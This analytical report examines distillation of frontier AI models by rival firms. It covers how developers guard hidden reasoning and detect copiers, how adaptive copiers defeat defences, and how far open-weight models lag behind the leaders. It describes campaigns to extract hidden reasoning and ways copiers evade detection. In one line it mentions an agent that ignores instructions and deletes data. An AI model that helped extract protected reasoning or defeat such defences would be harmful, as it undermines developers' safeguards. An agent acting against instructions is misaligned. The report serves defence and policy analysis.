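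The accusers also have something to gain. Anthropic competes with all seven companies, and several of them give away models that customers might otherwise pay Anthropic for. In its February disclosure, Anthropic argued that the campaigns strengthen the case for US export controls on chips, which it had long supported. It was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published the September report, as the US broadcaster WDBO noted. The US government is in a trade and technology dispute with China. These interests don't make the findings false, but they probably affect which ones the accusers publish and how they describe them. For example, "attack" is a strong word for using a paid service against its terms.

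### Replies from China

The accused companies have said little. Alibaba did not immediately answer a request for comment on the September report, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). It hadn't answered the state-run Global Times in June either. Moonshot didn't reply to CyberScoop about the accusation that it had copied Fable, but it says on its website that K3 still trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

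After Kratsios's accusation, China's Ministry of Commerce called the US charges a double standard and said they lacked "any actual evidence" (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). The spokesperson said that many US companies had themselves distilled Chinese models. In September the foreign ministry also dismissed the US advisory, as Stan (2026) reported in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

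The commerce ministry spokesperson's best argument is that Chinese models now appear too soon after the leading US models for distillation to explain their quality. Because training takes time, this is some evidence against the idea that a company copied the very latest model, but it is weaker evidence against copying in general. MiniMax needed only a day to start copying a new model, and a company can prepare for months using the outputs of older ones.

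*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, as saying that distillation is common throughout the industry and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder". Three months later, Anthropic named SenseTime as well. Distillation is in fact common, and US developers face lawsuits over the copyrighted works they used to train their own models. These facts bear on whether the complaints are fair, but they don't help a reviewer decide whether the copying took place or how well it worked.

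### How much the copying helped

In February, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and has worked on the open American Olmo models, used Anthropic's counts to estimate how much the copying could help. He assumed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, so the 16.4 million exchanges by Moonshot and MiniMax would total roughly 150 to 400 billion. The worked examples used to train Olmo 3 after pretraining contained 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thought ten times as many would be quite reasonable. By this estimate, the two companies had collected enough to improve their models meaningfully.

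Lambert still didn't consider distillation crucial. Training on a stronger model's answers sometimes makes the student worse, and finding out which answers help is a research problem that the copier has to solve alone. The best models also need a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which most of the computing power goes into the student's own attempts, and a teacher can't make those attempts for it. He expected large gains mainly where a company lacks its own training process for some skill, and he doubted that anyone could easily express the benefit as a number of months.

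Lambert called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. That was fair in February, but in July Anthropic counted about 80 times as many in two weeks. If his assumption about the length of each exchange also holds for Alibaba, its 151 million exchanges contained 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, far more than he was considering when he judged the effect of these campaigns.

In July, Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that distillation had contributed to K3 "at most to a relatively small degree", citing the model's high rankings and Moonshot's technical work. Moonshot says that changes to the architecture, together with better training methods and data, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2. But that figure doesn't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data, which could include answers from Claude. Lambert's estimate is informed, but he favours open models,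 had met some of the K3 team and was impressed by them, and wrote before Anthropic reported Moonshot's 23 million exchanges.

Toner reached a similar view in April. She told the Senate that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling US models and that this clearly helped them, but that public information didn't show by how much. Several other factors seemed to her at least as important. Some are legitimate, above all the originality of Chinese researchers, while others are not. Two weeks before she testified, hackers had taken four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading US developers. Anyone who obtains such data can train on it without querying the finished model.

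The US government's position is less uniform than the advisory suggests. In an April memo, the White House conceded that copied models don't match the originals' full performance, although they can appear to match it at a fraction of the cost. That fits K3's uneven results against Fable 5.1.

The counts show that several companies thought Claude's outputs were worth a large, sustained effort, but not that these companies would have been far behind without them, so the agencies' word "core" goes beyond the public evidence. If distillation does play a larger role, that would be partly good news for a pre-release review, because keeping a new model from these companies would hold them back considerably. But if Lambert and Toner are right, rivals would match its capabilities at nearly the same time with or without access to it.

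## Whether developers can prevent distillation

If a developer can slow copying, a released model's capabilities stay behind its safeguards for longer. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in July 2026 that technology could solve the distillation problem, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). Earlier that month, somebody had begun a coordinated effort to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. The company described the effort in September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*.

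To prevent distillation, developers hide or change part of what the model returns, refuse requests that look like attempts at copying, and search for groups of accounts that work together. It is hard to know which requests to refuse because copiers and customers ask for many of the same things. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) calls the two kinds of request indistinguishable from the API's side. Someone who wants a bug fixed and someone who wants training data about fixing bugs may send the same text. Attempts to make a model reveal its hidden reasoning are easier to recognise, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both concentrated on those.

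### Protecting the reasoning

Anthropic and OpenAI both have evidence that the reasoning is worth protecting. In Anthropic's experiment on software repair, a student model trained on full reasoning scored 8.6 points higher than one trained on summaries. OpenAI ran a similar comparison on programming and defensive security tasks. Students that received the exact traces did better than students that received summaries, even after light reinforcement learning (O’Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). Javaheri and colleagues, by contrast, found that reinforcement learning removed this advantage on hard mathematics. Perhaps the advantage shrinks gradually with more reinforcement learning, in which case a rival that trains heavily would lose less from seeing only summaries than OpenAI's result suggests. This is a guess, because the models and tasks also differed.

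Anthropic's main new measure detects changes to the earlier part of a long conversation. Claude's API returns the model's reasoning as an encrypted "thinking block", which the customer's program sends back with the next request so that Claude can build on it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a help page for customers, the API now checks that the instructions, tools and messages before the block are the same as when Claude wrote it. If they have changed, the API returns an error, unless the developer has chosen to have it remove the block and let Claude answer without its earlier reasoning. The check applies to all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On several other models, Anthropic applied it only to accounts opened since August 31, 2026, because it sees the most distillation among new accounts.

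On some models, a thinking block also works only in the account that produced it or a linked one, which makes it harder for copiers to move saved conversations to a new account after a ban. Anthropic also limits which models can read one another's reasoning. Its developer documentation, also titled *Preserved thinking*, gives the example that Opus 5.5 can't read Fable 5.1's blocks. Such limits keep a strong model's reasoning away from weaker models with weaker safeguards.

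OpenAI announced its own measures on November 20, in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. If a user edits an earlier message, its API drops the reasoning the model produced after that message. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, check the data the model passes to outside tools for leaked reasoning. OpenAI also trained its models to resist extraction.

### What the companies measured

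In October, Anthropic estimated that its new methods had cut the number of reasoning tokens that copiers extract by a factor of 10 to 100, or around 90 to 99 percent (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Anthropic considers these methods about as robust as the safeguards that stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons (杨, *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, 2026).

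That comparison may be premature. Anthropic describes its evidence as early, and the company had not yet faced a highly sophisticated, persistent attempt to get past the new measures. The check on new accounts had existed for only about six weeks. The estimate therefore mostly shows that the copiers' old methods stopped working. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so the measured amount would also have fallen if some copiers had switched to a method it doesn't recognise.

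OpenAI attacked its own models and counted how often the attacks succeeded. Attempts to extract reasoning from earlier requests succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) notes that these figures are averages from internal tests. DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026) reports that the success rate for extracting reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent. The tests used six attack models.

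The first result is a 270-fold reduction, but a copier would choose whichever kind of extraction works better. The copier's best success rate fell from 54.0 to 0.9 percent, a 60-fold reduction. If attempts are independent, one success now takes about 111 attempts on average instead of about two. Anthropic's August risk report set roughly 10,000 transcripts as the minimum for a successful copying campaign. Collecting that many would take about 1.1 million attempts, fewer than Alibaba's average daily number of exchanges with Claude last summer. Extraction is still conceivable at these rates, but it would be expensive and would produce over a million failed attempts that the developer could notice. A copier with a new method might do much better than the six attack models did.

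### Blocking requests and banning accounts

A classifier that blocks requests will sometimes block honest customers. Anthropic puts its false positive rate below 0.1 percent, according to 杨. Whether that is low enough depends on how common copying is. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a copier, and the classifier catches 90 percent of those requests and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others. Out of a million requests, it would flag 900 from copiers and 999 from honest customers, so more than half of the flagged requests would be from honest customers. If one request in 20 came from a copier, only about 2 percent of the flagged requests would be from honest customers.

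Refusing one request on that basis does little damage, since the customer can rephrase it. Banning an account would be much harsher, so a ban needs more evidence, such as many accounts that pay in the same way or send related requests at the same times. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts that it linked to distillation, and DoNews reports that OpenAI bans between several thousand and tens of thousands every week. These counts reflect the companies' effort, but they are poor evidence that the bans work, since a high weekly count could mean that the same groups keep opening new accounts.

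Companies that share information can find some groups copying their models that none of them would notice alone. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese copiers spread their requests over several providers to avoid detection and check the answers for signs of countermeasures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now tell one another about distillation attempts, according to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*.

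Developers also have to detect copying quickly, because a copier with even a few weeks of access can save a lot of text and keep it after being banned. OpenAI saw the first activity of the campaign against its hidden reasoning in the first week of July and announced on September 30 that it had disrupted the campaign, though it may have acted well before the announcement.

### Changing the answers

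A developer could also make its model's answers less useful for training without restricting customers' access. Jiang tested nine such defences. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 10,000 prompts in mathematics, programming and general conversation. Each defence altered these answers, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model then trained on the altered versions. Three defences paraphrased the answers, from lightly to heavily. Three replaced 5, 15 or 30 percent of the answers with plausible wrong ones. Two cut off long answers, and one removed the reasoning.

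Jiang then divided the student's score with each defence by its score without any, so a ratio of 1 means the defence gave no protection. Of the 27 ratios, from nine defences on three tests, 26 lay between 0.930 and 1.026. The exception was removing the reasoning, which lowered the student's mathematics score from 67.8 to 31.4 percent, a ratio of 0.46, but did not harm its programming. With heavy paraphrasing, the mathematics score rose slightly, to 69.4 percent. When 30 percent of the answers were wrong, the student was somewhat worse at conversation but scored 93.9 percent in programming, compared with 91.5 percent without a defence.

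Programming may have been unaffected because a finished program contains most of the reasoning behind it, whereas a bare number doesn't show how anyone reached it. The student was also a capable model before the experiment, so it may have had little left to learn about the fairly short programming problems in the test, in which case any defence would have looked useless.

The experiment also removed more than commercial services do. Jiang ran the teacher with its separate thinking mode off, so the defence deleted the explanation in the answer itself. Services that hide a long reasoning trace still return an explanation or a summary, and students can learn from those. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) found that students trained on summaries from leading commercial models gained more than a trivial amount of ability.

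Jiang's copier was deliberately simple, asking each question once and training on whatever answer it got. A more skilful copier should do at least as well, so the eight defences that failed would probably fail against it too, but it is less certain that the ninth would still work. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. It describes a copier by the number of requests it can make, the number of different prompts it has, and the API features it can use. A claim that a defence works means little unless its developer specifies all three.

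Libon and colleagues examine antidistillation sampling, a method that changes which tokens the teacher model chooses as it writes. It favours tokens that would make a stand-in student model worse, but is meant to keep the teacher's answers correct. In earlier tests on school-level mathematics, the student lost about 40 percent of its accuracy and the teacher about 20 percent. Libon and colleagues found that simple processing of the collected answers raised the student's accuracy significantly, and that small, realistic changes in the assumed copier could reverse the conclusion about whether the defence works. They worry that companies and regulators will rely on protection that nobody has tested against a capable opponent.

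Allouah and colleagues reached a similar result by modelling distillation as a game in which each side responds to the other. They compared a passive student, which trains equally on everything it receives, with one that adapts to the defence. Against the best existing defences, adapting raised the student's accuracy by roughly 50 percent, so a defence that seems to hold a passive student to 30 percent accuracy would hold an adaptive one to about 45 percent. The adaptive student made no extra requests, so a copier with more resources could do better. Further training can also erase the apparent benefit of some defences.

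These tests used small models and mostly mathematics, so the percentages won't carry over to a copier of a frontier model. The weakness in the earlier tests is more general, because researchers had tried their defences on copiers that didn't react, and real copiers have the money and motive to do so. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's six attack models and Anthropic's six weeks of experience.

### Useful answers and protected answers

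Much of what makes an answer useful to a customer also makes it useful for training a copy of the model. Suppose an engineer asks how much weight a shelf can hold. A full answer states the assumptions and works through the calculation to reach 42 kilograms. The engineer can check the steps and notice if the model has assumed the wrong kind of wood, and a student model can learn to do such calculations from the same steps. If the developer returns only "42", the student learns much less, but the engineer has to trust the number. A test that checks only final answers would not detect this loss to the engineer.

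Allouah and colleagues express this conflict in a formula. Let p(y) be the probability that the undefended teacher gives answer y, and v(y) the value of that answer to a student. Among all defences that change the teacher's behaviour by a given amount, the most effective one against a fixed student gives each answer a new probability

p′(y) ∝ p(y) × e^(−λv(y))

where λ sets the strength of the defence, and the symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the teacher would give a full solution 80 percent of the time and a bare answer 20 percent of the time, and that their values to a student are 1 and 0. With λ = 2, the share of full solutions falls to about 35 percent. The defence makes the teacher withhold exactly the answers that teach the most, and customers often want those too.

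Antidistillation sampling also requires extra computing power because it uses a second model to estimate what a student would learn. In one test, Allouah and colleagues put its overhead at 2.9 times the teacher's running time, compared with 1.6 times for their own simpler method.

Protecting only the hidden reasoning is less disruptive for most customers, but it still creates work for some. Many programs shorten a long conversation by summarising its older parts, or change the available tools halfway through, and Anthropic's new check may force developers to rewrite them. Developers can instead let the API drop the affected reasoning, but Claude may then write many more tokens, and Anthropic recommends this option only as a stopgap. A company that deletes a customer's personal data from a conversation must also delete all of Claude's reasoning after the point where the data first appeared.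 Customers who leave conversations unchanged do benefit, because the API can reuse earlier work, which makes it faster and cheaper.

O'Shei objects to hidden reasoning for a different reason. When an AI agent works alone on a long task, its reasoning often shows the first sign that it has stopped following instructions, and a user who can't see it may find out only after the agent has deleted something important. Hiding the reasoning does reduce safety, though the developer can still monitor it on the user's behalf.

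A developer can avoid many of these drawbacks by degrading answers only for suspected copiers. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) proposes altering the teacher model's internal activity for flagged users so that it writes in a style that is bad for training, such as with heavy jargon or an irrelevant digression, while mostly keeping the final answer correct. The copier receives no warning and may spend a lot of money on poor data before noticing. But the method assumes accurate detection, and an honest customer flagged by mistake gets worse answers without knowing why, whereas a refusal would at least show them there was a problem to complain about.

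### How much longer copying could take

Cutting the data a rival harvests by 90 percent should make its model less than 90 percent worse. The rival may have collected far more than it needed, and a model usually learns less from the last million examples than from the first. In the scaling law for pretraining, the part of the error that depends on data is B / Dᵝ, where D is the number of training tokens and B and β are constants. With β = 0.3, a tenth of the data would double that part of the error, and a hundredth would quadruple it. Copied data may follow a different law, but ability is unlikely to fall in proportion to the number of tokens.

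A defense's effect on copying time depends on how much of that time the copier spends collecting data. In the following invented example, copying an undefended model takes four months, with one week (0.25 months) spent collecting data and the rest spent training. An independent rival would catch up after eight months. The last column gives the longest delay that any pre-release review could add, which is the independent catch-up time minus the copying time, or zero if copying takes longer.

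| Case | Months collecting | Months training | Copying time | First rival after release | Longest delay from a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.25 | 3.75 | 4 | month 4 | 4 months |
| Collection 90% slower | 2.5 | 3.75 | 6.25 | month 6.25 | 1.75 months |
| Collection 99% slower | 25 | 3.75 | 28.75 | month 8 | none |
| Collection 99% slower, but the copier trains longer on summaries | 0.25 | 4.75 | 5 | month 5 | 3 months |

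If copiers had no alternative, the reductions that Anthropic reports could add two to four months to the time before a released model has a rival. Such defences would also leave less need to delay release for review, because a delay can't postpone the first rival if copying takes longer than independent development. A developer with well-tested defences could reasonably release a model sooner, as long as its safeguards against misuse are good and reviewers have had time to warn defenders.

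The last row seems more realistic because copiers have alternatives. They can train on summaries and final answers, which developers can't hide because customers need them, and make up some of the difference with their own reinforcement learning. They can also switch to a less protected model, as Zhipu reportedly did. Even excellent defences at one company may therefore hardly change how long it takes to copy a skill that several models share.

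Defences probably delay the copying of a skill that only the newest model has by weeks or a few months, and the copying of ordinary programming skills by less. They don't stop anyone from stealing a model's weights or developing the same skills independently. They also become weaker as copiers study them, so a measure that worked in October may not work on the next model. Toner told the Senate that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access, and a company losing customers to open models will be tempted to choose access.

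Reviewers could test the defences along with the model. The developer would give an independent team the same access as a paying customer. The team would adapt to the defences it found and train a student model on the answers it collected. A second student would train on the original model's full output. If the first student did about as well as the second, the defences would add very little to the time needed to copy the model.

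## How far followers lag behind the leading models

Defences may slow distillation by weeks or months, but followers also catch up through their own research. A follower's capability lag reflects all the ways it catches up. Researchers measure this lag by taking the follower's test score and counting how many months earlier a leading model first scored as high. Most recent estimates for open-weight models fall between three and eight months.

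DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on April 24, 2026, scores 149.2 on an index of general ability kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. OpenAI's GPT-5, released on August 7, 2025, scores 150.0. DeepSeek had therefore almost reached a level that the leaders had reached eight and a half months earlier.

### From index points to months

Because a single test can't separate models that all score near the top, the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests of different difficulty. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains that it uses a method from the study of exams. In its usual form, a model of ability C should get this score on a test:

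expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here D is the difficulty of the test, and a describes how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch AI chooses the values that best reproduce all the known scores, so the models don't all have to take the same tests. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on average since January, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11. A gap in points becomes a gap in time if we know how fast the leaders improve:

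lag in months ≈ 12 × gap in points / points gained per year

The highest score on the index rose from 136.6 in September 2024 (OpenAI's o1-mini) to 162.5 in June 2026 (Claude Fable 5), about 15 points a year. At that pace, a rise of 8 points takes 6.4 months, but Epoch AI measured a lag of four months.

The lag in months is short partly because the leaders recently sped up, which shortens the lag even if the gap in ability stays the same. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the top score rose by 11.4 points in six and a half months, or about 21 points a year. At that rate, an 8-point gap equals only 4.6 months. Among the older models that didn't write out their reasoning, the top score rose by just 6 points a year, so the same gap would have equaled 16 months.

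The other reason is how Epoch AI treats ties. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if that model scored higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations, even if it was probably a little worse. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months, close to the 6.4 from the simple calculation. The tie rule therefore accounts for most of the difference. Six months is the better estimate of how far behind the followers were, though a cautious reviewer might still plan for four months.

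In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated the average lag since January 2023 at about three months (3.5, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3). That estimate also counted ties, but it averaged over levels of ability instead of days. The lag varied a lot. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while Meta's open Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model for a time in 2024. Because the interval is so wide and the method changed, the rise from three months to four is not good evidence that open models fell further behind.

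### Why estimates for the same model differ

DeepSeek itself wrote that V4 trailed the leading models "by approximately 3 to 6 months", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). CAISI put the lag at about eight months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking and gives a different lag for each of two kinds of task.

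| Basis of the comparison | Closest US model | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Test results that DeepSeek published | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| DeepSeek's own statement | not one model | 3 to 6 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack | below Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 months |
| CAISI's tests in five fields | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
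| Epoch AI's index | just below GPT-5 | 8.5 months |

The choice of tests explains much of the spread. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent on three sets of competition mathematics problems, about the same as the leading US models. It did much worse on two tests whose questions aren't public. On PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another language, it scored 44 percent, compared with 60 for Opus 4.6 and 78 for GPT-5.5. On a set of abstract puzzles, it scored 46 percent, compared with 63 for Opus 4.6 and 79 for GPT-5.5.

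In June, Z.ai placed its GLM-5.2 model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in programming, which would mean a lag of two months at most. But CAISI found that it scored 42 percent on PortBench, compared with 61 percent for Opus 4.8, and that overall it was about level with GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

A forum study of 17 tests found the same pattern more widely. It measured how long after a closed model passed a given score on a test an open model passed the same score. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The lag may be shorter on public tests because developers can train on the questions, by accident or on purpose, or keep adjusting a model until it does well on a well-known test. A follower with fewer customers may also rely more on public tests to see whether its model is improving.

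The lag measured on private tests may be somewhat too high. Researchers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies rather than the developer's own service, and faulty set-ups there can lower the models' scores. Some of the "private" tests had also partly leaked to the leading developers. Still, tests that followers couldn't prepare for are the better guide to how their models will do on new problems.

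### Criticisms of the eight-month estimate

CAISI uses a simpler statistical model than Epoch AI does. Each AI model i has one ability, θᵢ, each task j has one difficulty, δⱼ, and the probability of success is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

It then converts abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. These scores predict that if DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 will solve it about 93 percent of the time.

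CAISI says it committed to its set of tests beforehand and did not select them by their results. This matters because people could easily suspect a US agency of choosing tests that make Chinese models look bad, especially when outsiders can't inspect all the questions. CAISI also ran the downloaded weights on its own servers and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a science test, which makes a faulty set-up unlikely.

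Making choices in advance deals with cherry-picking, but some of those choices remain debatable. CAISI weighted the five fields equally, although its DeepSeek results for hacking and abstract reasoning came from one test each, and it estimated the hacking score from only part of the hacking test. A single ability score also hides that DeepSeek's model beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics but trailed it badly elsewhere. CAISI gave all the models the same simple software for using tools, which may not suit them equally well. It acknowledges that its scores on one software test tend to be lower than other evaluators'.

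These choices could move the estimate by a few months in either direction, but Epoch AI's index, which combines a different set of tests, puts DeepSeek's model in almost the same place, so a lag of eight months is plausible for this model. That lag is consistent with the four-month average for open models, because Epoch AI compares the leaders with whichever open model is best at the time. Kimi K2.6 came out four days before DeepSeek V4 Pro and scored almost 2 points higher. Even without counting ties, Kimi K2.6 was five to six and a half months behind.

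CAISI's estimate of a six-month lag for GLM-5.2 isn't fully comparable with its estimate of eight months for DeepSeek either, because the tests it lists for GLM-5.2 no longer include the abstract puzzles, one of DeepSeek's weakest areas. The lag may therefore have shrunk by less than two months, or not at all.

### The lag in hacking skills

Reviewers who hold back a model because of its hacking ability need to know how far followers lag in that skill. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking a cipher. On both easy and hard tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older.

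AISI also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a 32-step task that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck. The models may lack the hacking knowledge for a particular step or may lose track of a long plan, but the results don't show which. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

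Together these results give a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months that AISI had measured for models released between January and September 2025. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking, which puts it four months behind. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open models, because it didn't look for the prompts and tools that would get the best results from them.

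The newest estimate of the lag is a little longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking and matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The tests differ from AISI's, so we can't conclude that the gap grew again. But it may have, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. AISI warned that its July estimate didn't predict whether open models would reproduce those jumps as quickly as they had matched earlier progress.

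A model half a year behind the leading ones can still do serious damage. Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model used the fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack cost about $1,000 to make and needed only one click from the victim.

### Kimi K3 as a test of the estimates

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* suggested that the US lead had collapsed, citing K3's first place in a web-design ranking and its low price. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, a popular combination of tests, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol. scaling01 calculated that K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on that index.

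K3 scores 157.3 on Epoch AI's index, between GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2), released on February 5, and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6), released on March 5. K3 was therefore 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The 90 percent interval for its score is 154.7 to 159.7, which widens the plausible lag to roughly four to seven months.

K3 should have matched the best models of mid-November 2025, which scored between 150 and 153, if it was eight months behind, or GPT-5.4 Pro, the leader in mid-March, if it was four months behind. Its score was much closer to GPT-5.4 Pro's. K3 was therefore a real advance on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was more than eight months behind on the same index, but it still trailed the leading models by a margin within the range that Epoch AI had already described.

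The two indexes rate K3 differently because they give weight to different skills. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, according to scaling01, and K3 is good at both. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3's first results were worse than those of GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. In Moonshot's own comparison on 35 tests, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. None of the tests covered hacking, biology or chemistry.

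K3 was further behind on hacking. On average it reached step 17 of AISI's 32-step network attack, while the best US models reached step 28.5 and GLM-5.2 reached step 11 (UK AISI and CAISI). The two institutes did not convert this gap into months, and their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability is very uncertain because it rests on a single test of 41 tasks. The results on the skills that reviews are meant to control don't support concluding from the web-design ranking that a delay could achieve almost nothing.

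### Unreleased models and other US developers

All of these figures compare followers with models that were already on the market, and they show how long ago the leaders had the ability that a follower has now. A reviewer with a new model needs to know how long it will take for some follower to match that model, which nobody can measure in advance.

scaling01 tried to forecast it for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7. From Anthropic's own figures, scaling01 put the model at about 161 on Epoch AI's index, with an interval of 158 to 166. If Chinese models continue on their overall trend, they will reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement. On the steeper trends of Moonshot and Z.ai alone, they will do so in late December 2026, after about eight and a half to nine months. Anthropic's employees had used a version of Mythos since February 24, which adds another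 six weeks to any lag that we count from internal use. These forecasts extend straight lines from few data points, and both Mythos's score and the future pace are uncertain.

A review that delays a leader's release also shortens the measured lag. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and a follower matches it in July. The measured lag is six months if the leader releases its model at once, but four if a review delays the release until March, even though the follower hasn't improved. scaling01 suspects that something like this made K3 look closer to the leading models than it was, because US developers were holding back stronger models while the rules for releasing them were unclear. Epoch AI warns that its index leaves out unreleased models, so it may understate the gap.

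The closest rival to a leading US model is usually another US model. In February 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came within half a point of GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. When Fable 5 took the lead in June, it was less than a point ahead of OpenAI's best model, well within the margin of error. But the models that xAI and Meta released in July were about seven months behind the leaders, and both scored lower than K3.

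Delaying only one leading US developer may postpone a capability by just a month or two, since a US competitor will soon offer it. If the government reviews all the leading US developers, the next model to match them will probably be an open-weight Chinese one, several months later. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, both open and closed, have trailed the US leaders by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

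### How falling costs help followers

Falling costs let followers catch up without copying. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year, halving every 3.2 months. Some costs have fallen much faster. Scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents within 18 months, a 750-fold drop.

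These are the costs of running a model, not of training one, and they matter for misuse because they determine who can afford to use a dangerous skill once a model has it. By August 2025, Epoch AI had found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models.

Some of the improvements that make models cheaper to run, such as better chips and smaller models that do the same work, also make them cheaper to train. We don't know that training costs fall as fast as running costs, but if they do, a follower with a quarter of the leader's budget could afford to match the leader's result after two halvings, or 6.5 months. At the slower rate that Pilz and colleagues found for image recognition, it would take 13 months. We might therefore expect a lag of around half a year from falling costs alone, as long as followers learn the new methods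 quickly.

Prices support this, although they are an imperfect measure of costs. AISI found that on hacking tasks both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro 28 cents. The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests that distillation and Chinese government subsidies help keep DeepSeek's prices low. But the price advantage was much smaller against GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap US model of similar ability. On the seven tests CAISI compared, DeepSeek's model ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. A US developer had also made this level of ability cheap, so subsidies and Chinese copying cannot fully explain the low prices.

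### Why a lag doesn't measure distillation

We can't tell from a follower's lag alone how much time distillation saved. Suppose a model arrives five months after the leader's. If its developer would have needed six months without any copied data, distillation saved one month. If it would have needed twelve, distillation saved seven. To tell these cases apart, we would need the independent catch-up time from the delay formula.

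Changes over time don't settle how much distillation helps followers either. scaling01 noticed that Chinese developers had improved faster than US ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025, and wondered whether large-scale distillation began then. But the faster improvement could have other causes, since it is generally easier to follow a path that others have found, and the index consists largely of skills that developers can practise with reinforcement learning. scaling01 had also picked out the two fastest-growing Chinese companies, and doesn't consider the estimate particularly good.

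Comparing the lag in different skills may be more informative. If followers depend on distillation, they should be further behind in areas where the leaders' filters block the answers. K3's weak hacking results fit that prediction, as The Decoder argues, but GLM-5.2 was less far behind in hacking than overall, by four months rather than six on CAISI's measure. Z.ai could have collected hacking answers from a less protected model, as Anthropic says the company did for GLM-5.3, or developed the skill itself.

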